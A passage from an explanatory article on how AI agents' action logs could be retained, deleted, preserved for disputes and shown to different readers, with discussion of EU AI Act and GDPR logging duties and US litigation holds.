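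Shi and DiFranzo suggest *selective preservation* for such cases, in which the company stops deleting the relevant evidence when a dispute begins. Maria could press "Keep everything about this email" before 26 December, and the software would keep the search and the drafts but not her clinic appointment.

Deleting a whole receipt would break the hash chain, so the software should store each receipt's content separately and put only a salted hash of it in the chain. It can then delete the content and the salt but keep the hash, so the chain still shows that a receipt existed without revealing its content.

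The schedule must also cover copies. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a file that a user adds to a project stays there until the user deletes the file or the project, unless a workspace policy removes it earlier. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser has its own browsing history with a separate delete button. Maria could delete the Lisbon chat and still leave a copy of the itinerary in a project and the airline's pages in the browser history. One "Delete this request" button should delete all of these and list anything it couldn't delete.

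### A separate view for each reader

Several people may need evidence about the same action, but few of them need Maria's whole trace. Shi and DiFranzo propose different views for the user, the developer, the auditor and affected third parties, all linked to one action identifier. Applied to the email, the views could contain:

| Reader | What the view contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
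| Maria | Full address and text, the agent's choice of recipient, the other matching contact, a way to send a correction | Routine steps, unless she expands them |
| Developer | The steps, errors and software versions, with "contact 1" and "contact 2" in place of names | The text of the email and Maria's other messages |
| Auditor | Maria's instruction, the agent's permissions, any approval, the policy and model versions | Pages unrelated to the dispute |
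| Ana Duarte | Which company's agent sent the message, for whom, and where to report a mistake | Everything else in Maria's accounts |

The shared identifier keeps these accounts consistent. If the developer's view shows two matching contacts and Maria's shows one, an auditor can compare both with the original entry. A private user rarely has an auditor, but a bank employee handling her complaint or an expert in a lawsuit could make the same comparison.

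Ana Duarte's view could also help Maria catch the error. A line below the email might read "Maria's AI agent sent this message. Wrong person?" with a link. Ana knows at once that she has nothing to do with the project, but Maria may not open her log for days. The link should contain a long random code that opens only this one action, because someone who sees "request 8841" in a link might try 8842. The linked page shouldn't show Maria's exact instruction. Shi and DiFranzo want affected people to see the claimed basis for an action, but "on Maria's request" is enough for someone who may be a stranger.

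Jonas also needs a view that shows the line the agent deleted and has a button to restore it. Only one of the 63 documents clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it dealt with AI systems in general rather than agents. The proposal for separate views comes from this review, and Shi and DiFranzo did not test whether people like Ana and Jonas would understand or use the views.

Codex users can share a read-only snapshot of a chat, which leaves out the tool calls. This protects some private data, but a colleague would need the tool calls to check the agent's work. OpenAI also warns that the snapshot may still contain file paths, diffs and images. In October 2026, it introduced locked chats, which are hidden from the normal history and search until the user enters a PIN or unlocks them with their device. Locking helps keep a chat private from a partner or colleague who picks up the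 user's phone, but it doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps the conversation.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems. These include AI for certain uses in hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the supplier to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 puts a similar duty on organisations that use the system. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

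Moving a trip to Lisbon isn't on the list, so these rules normally wouldn't cover Maria's agent. They might cover the same agent if a company used it to screen job applicants, but the applicants still wouldn't receive the log, which is meant for the companies and the authorities that supervise them. Article 86 lets people affected by certain high-risk decisions ask for an explanation of the system's role, which is different from a history of its actions.

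The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more useful to Maria because it applies to personal data in any kind of system. Its exemption for people's purely personal activities doesn't cover the company that runs the agent, and it may not cover Maria either, since hers is a work trip. The company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The regulation doesn't set a number of days, so the company has to justify its own retention periods.

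Article 15 gives Maria the right to a copy of her personal data, which should include log entries about what the agent did in her accounts. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer could find out when and why employees had looked at his data, though normally not their names. Maria could therefore ask when and why the agent company's staff had opened her log. The ruling concerned look-ups by employees, so it doesn't settle whether a company must explain every read by an agent.

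The right of access is still a poor substitute for an activity history. The company usually has a month to answer, plus two more for complex requests, while Maria has 24 hours to cancel her flight. The answer has to be intelligible, but the regulation doesn't require a timeline, a diff or an undo button. The company may also withhold details to protect other people, which could include the wrong Ana's address. Neither law gives a consumer a readable history of an agent's actions when she needs it.

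### Records in a lawsuit

A lawsuit can mean that records are kept longer and read by more people. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant electronic records that the other side controls, and a court can order someone outside the case to hand over records. Judges can restrict who sees them, but the user may have deleted a conversation because she wanted nobody to see it.

In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, for the copyright case brought by The New York Times. The order suspended OpenAI's normal deletion of consumer chats for several months, although these users had no part in the dispute. OpenAI told them that the order did not change their control over the use of their chats for training. Its stated 30-day deletion period has an exception for legal obligations. A company can keep a chat under such an order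 without showing it to the other side, but keeping it makes later disclosure possible.

Encrypting the log with Maria's own key would limit what the agent's company could hand over. But neither encryption nor storing the log on her phone would protect it from a court order against Maria herself. If the airline sued her, or she sued the airline, the airline's lawyers could ask for the entries about the flight and perhaps for more.

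A short retention period reduces the records available in such a case only if they are deleted before anyone expects a dispute. Once Maria has good reason to expect a lawsuit, deleting relevant entries can lead to penalties, even if the software deletes them on schedule. The "Keep everything" button should therefore pause automatic deletion for the disputed request, both on her devices and on the company's servers, and let the rest of her history expire as planned.
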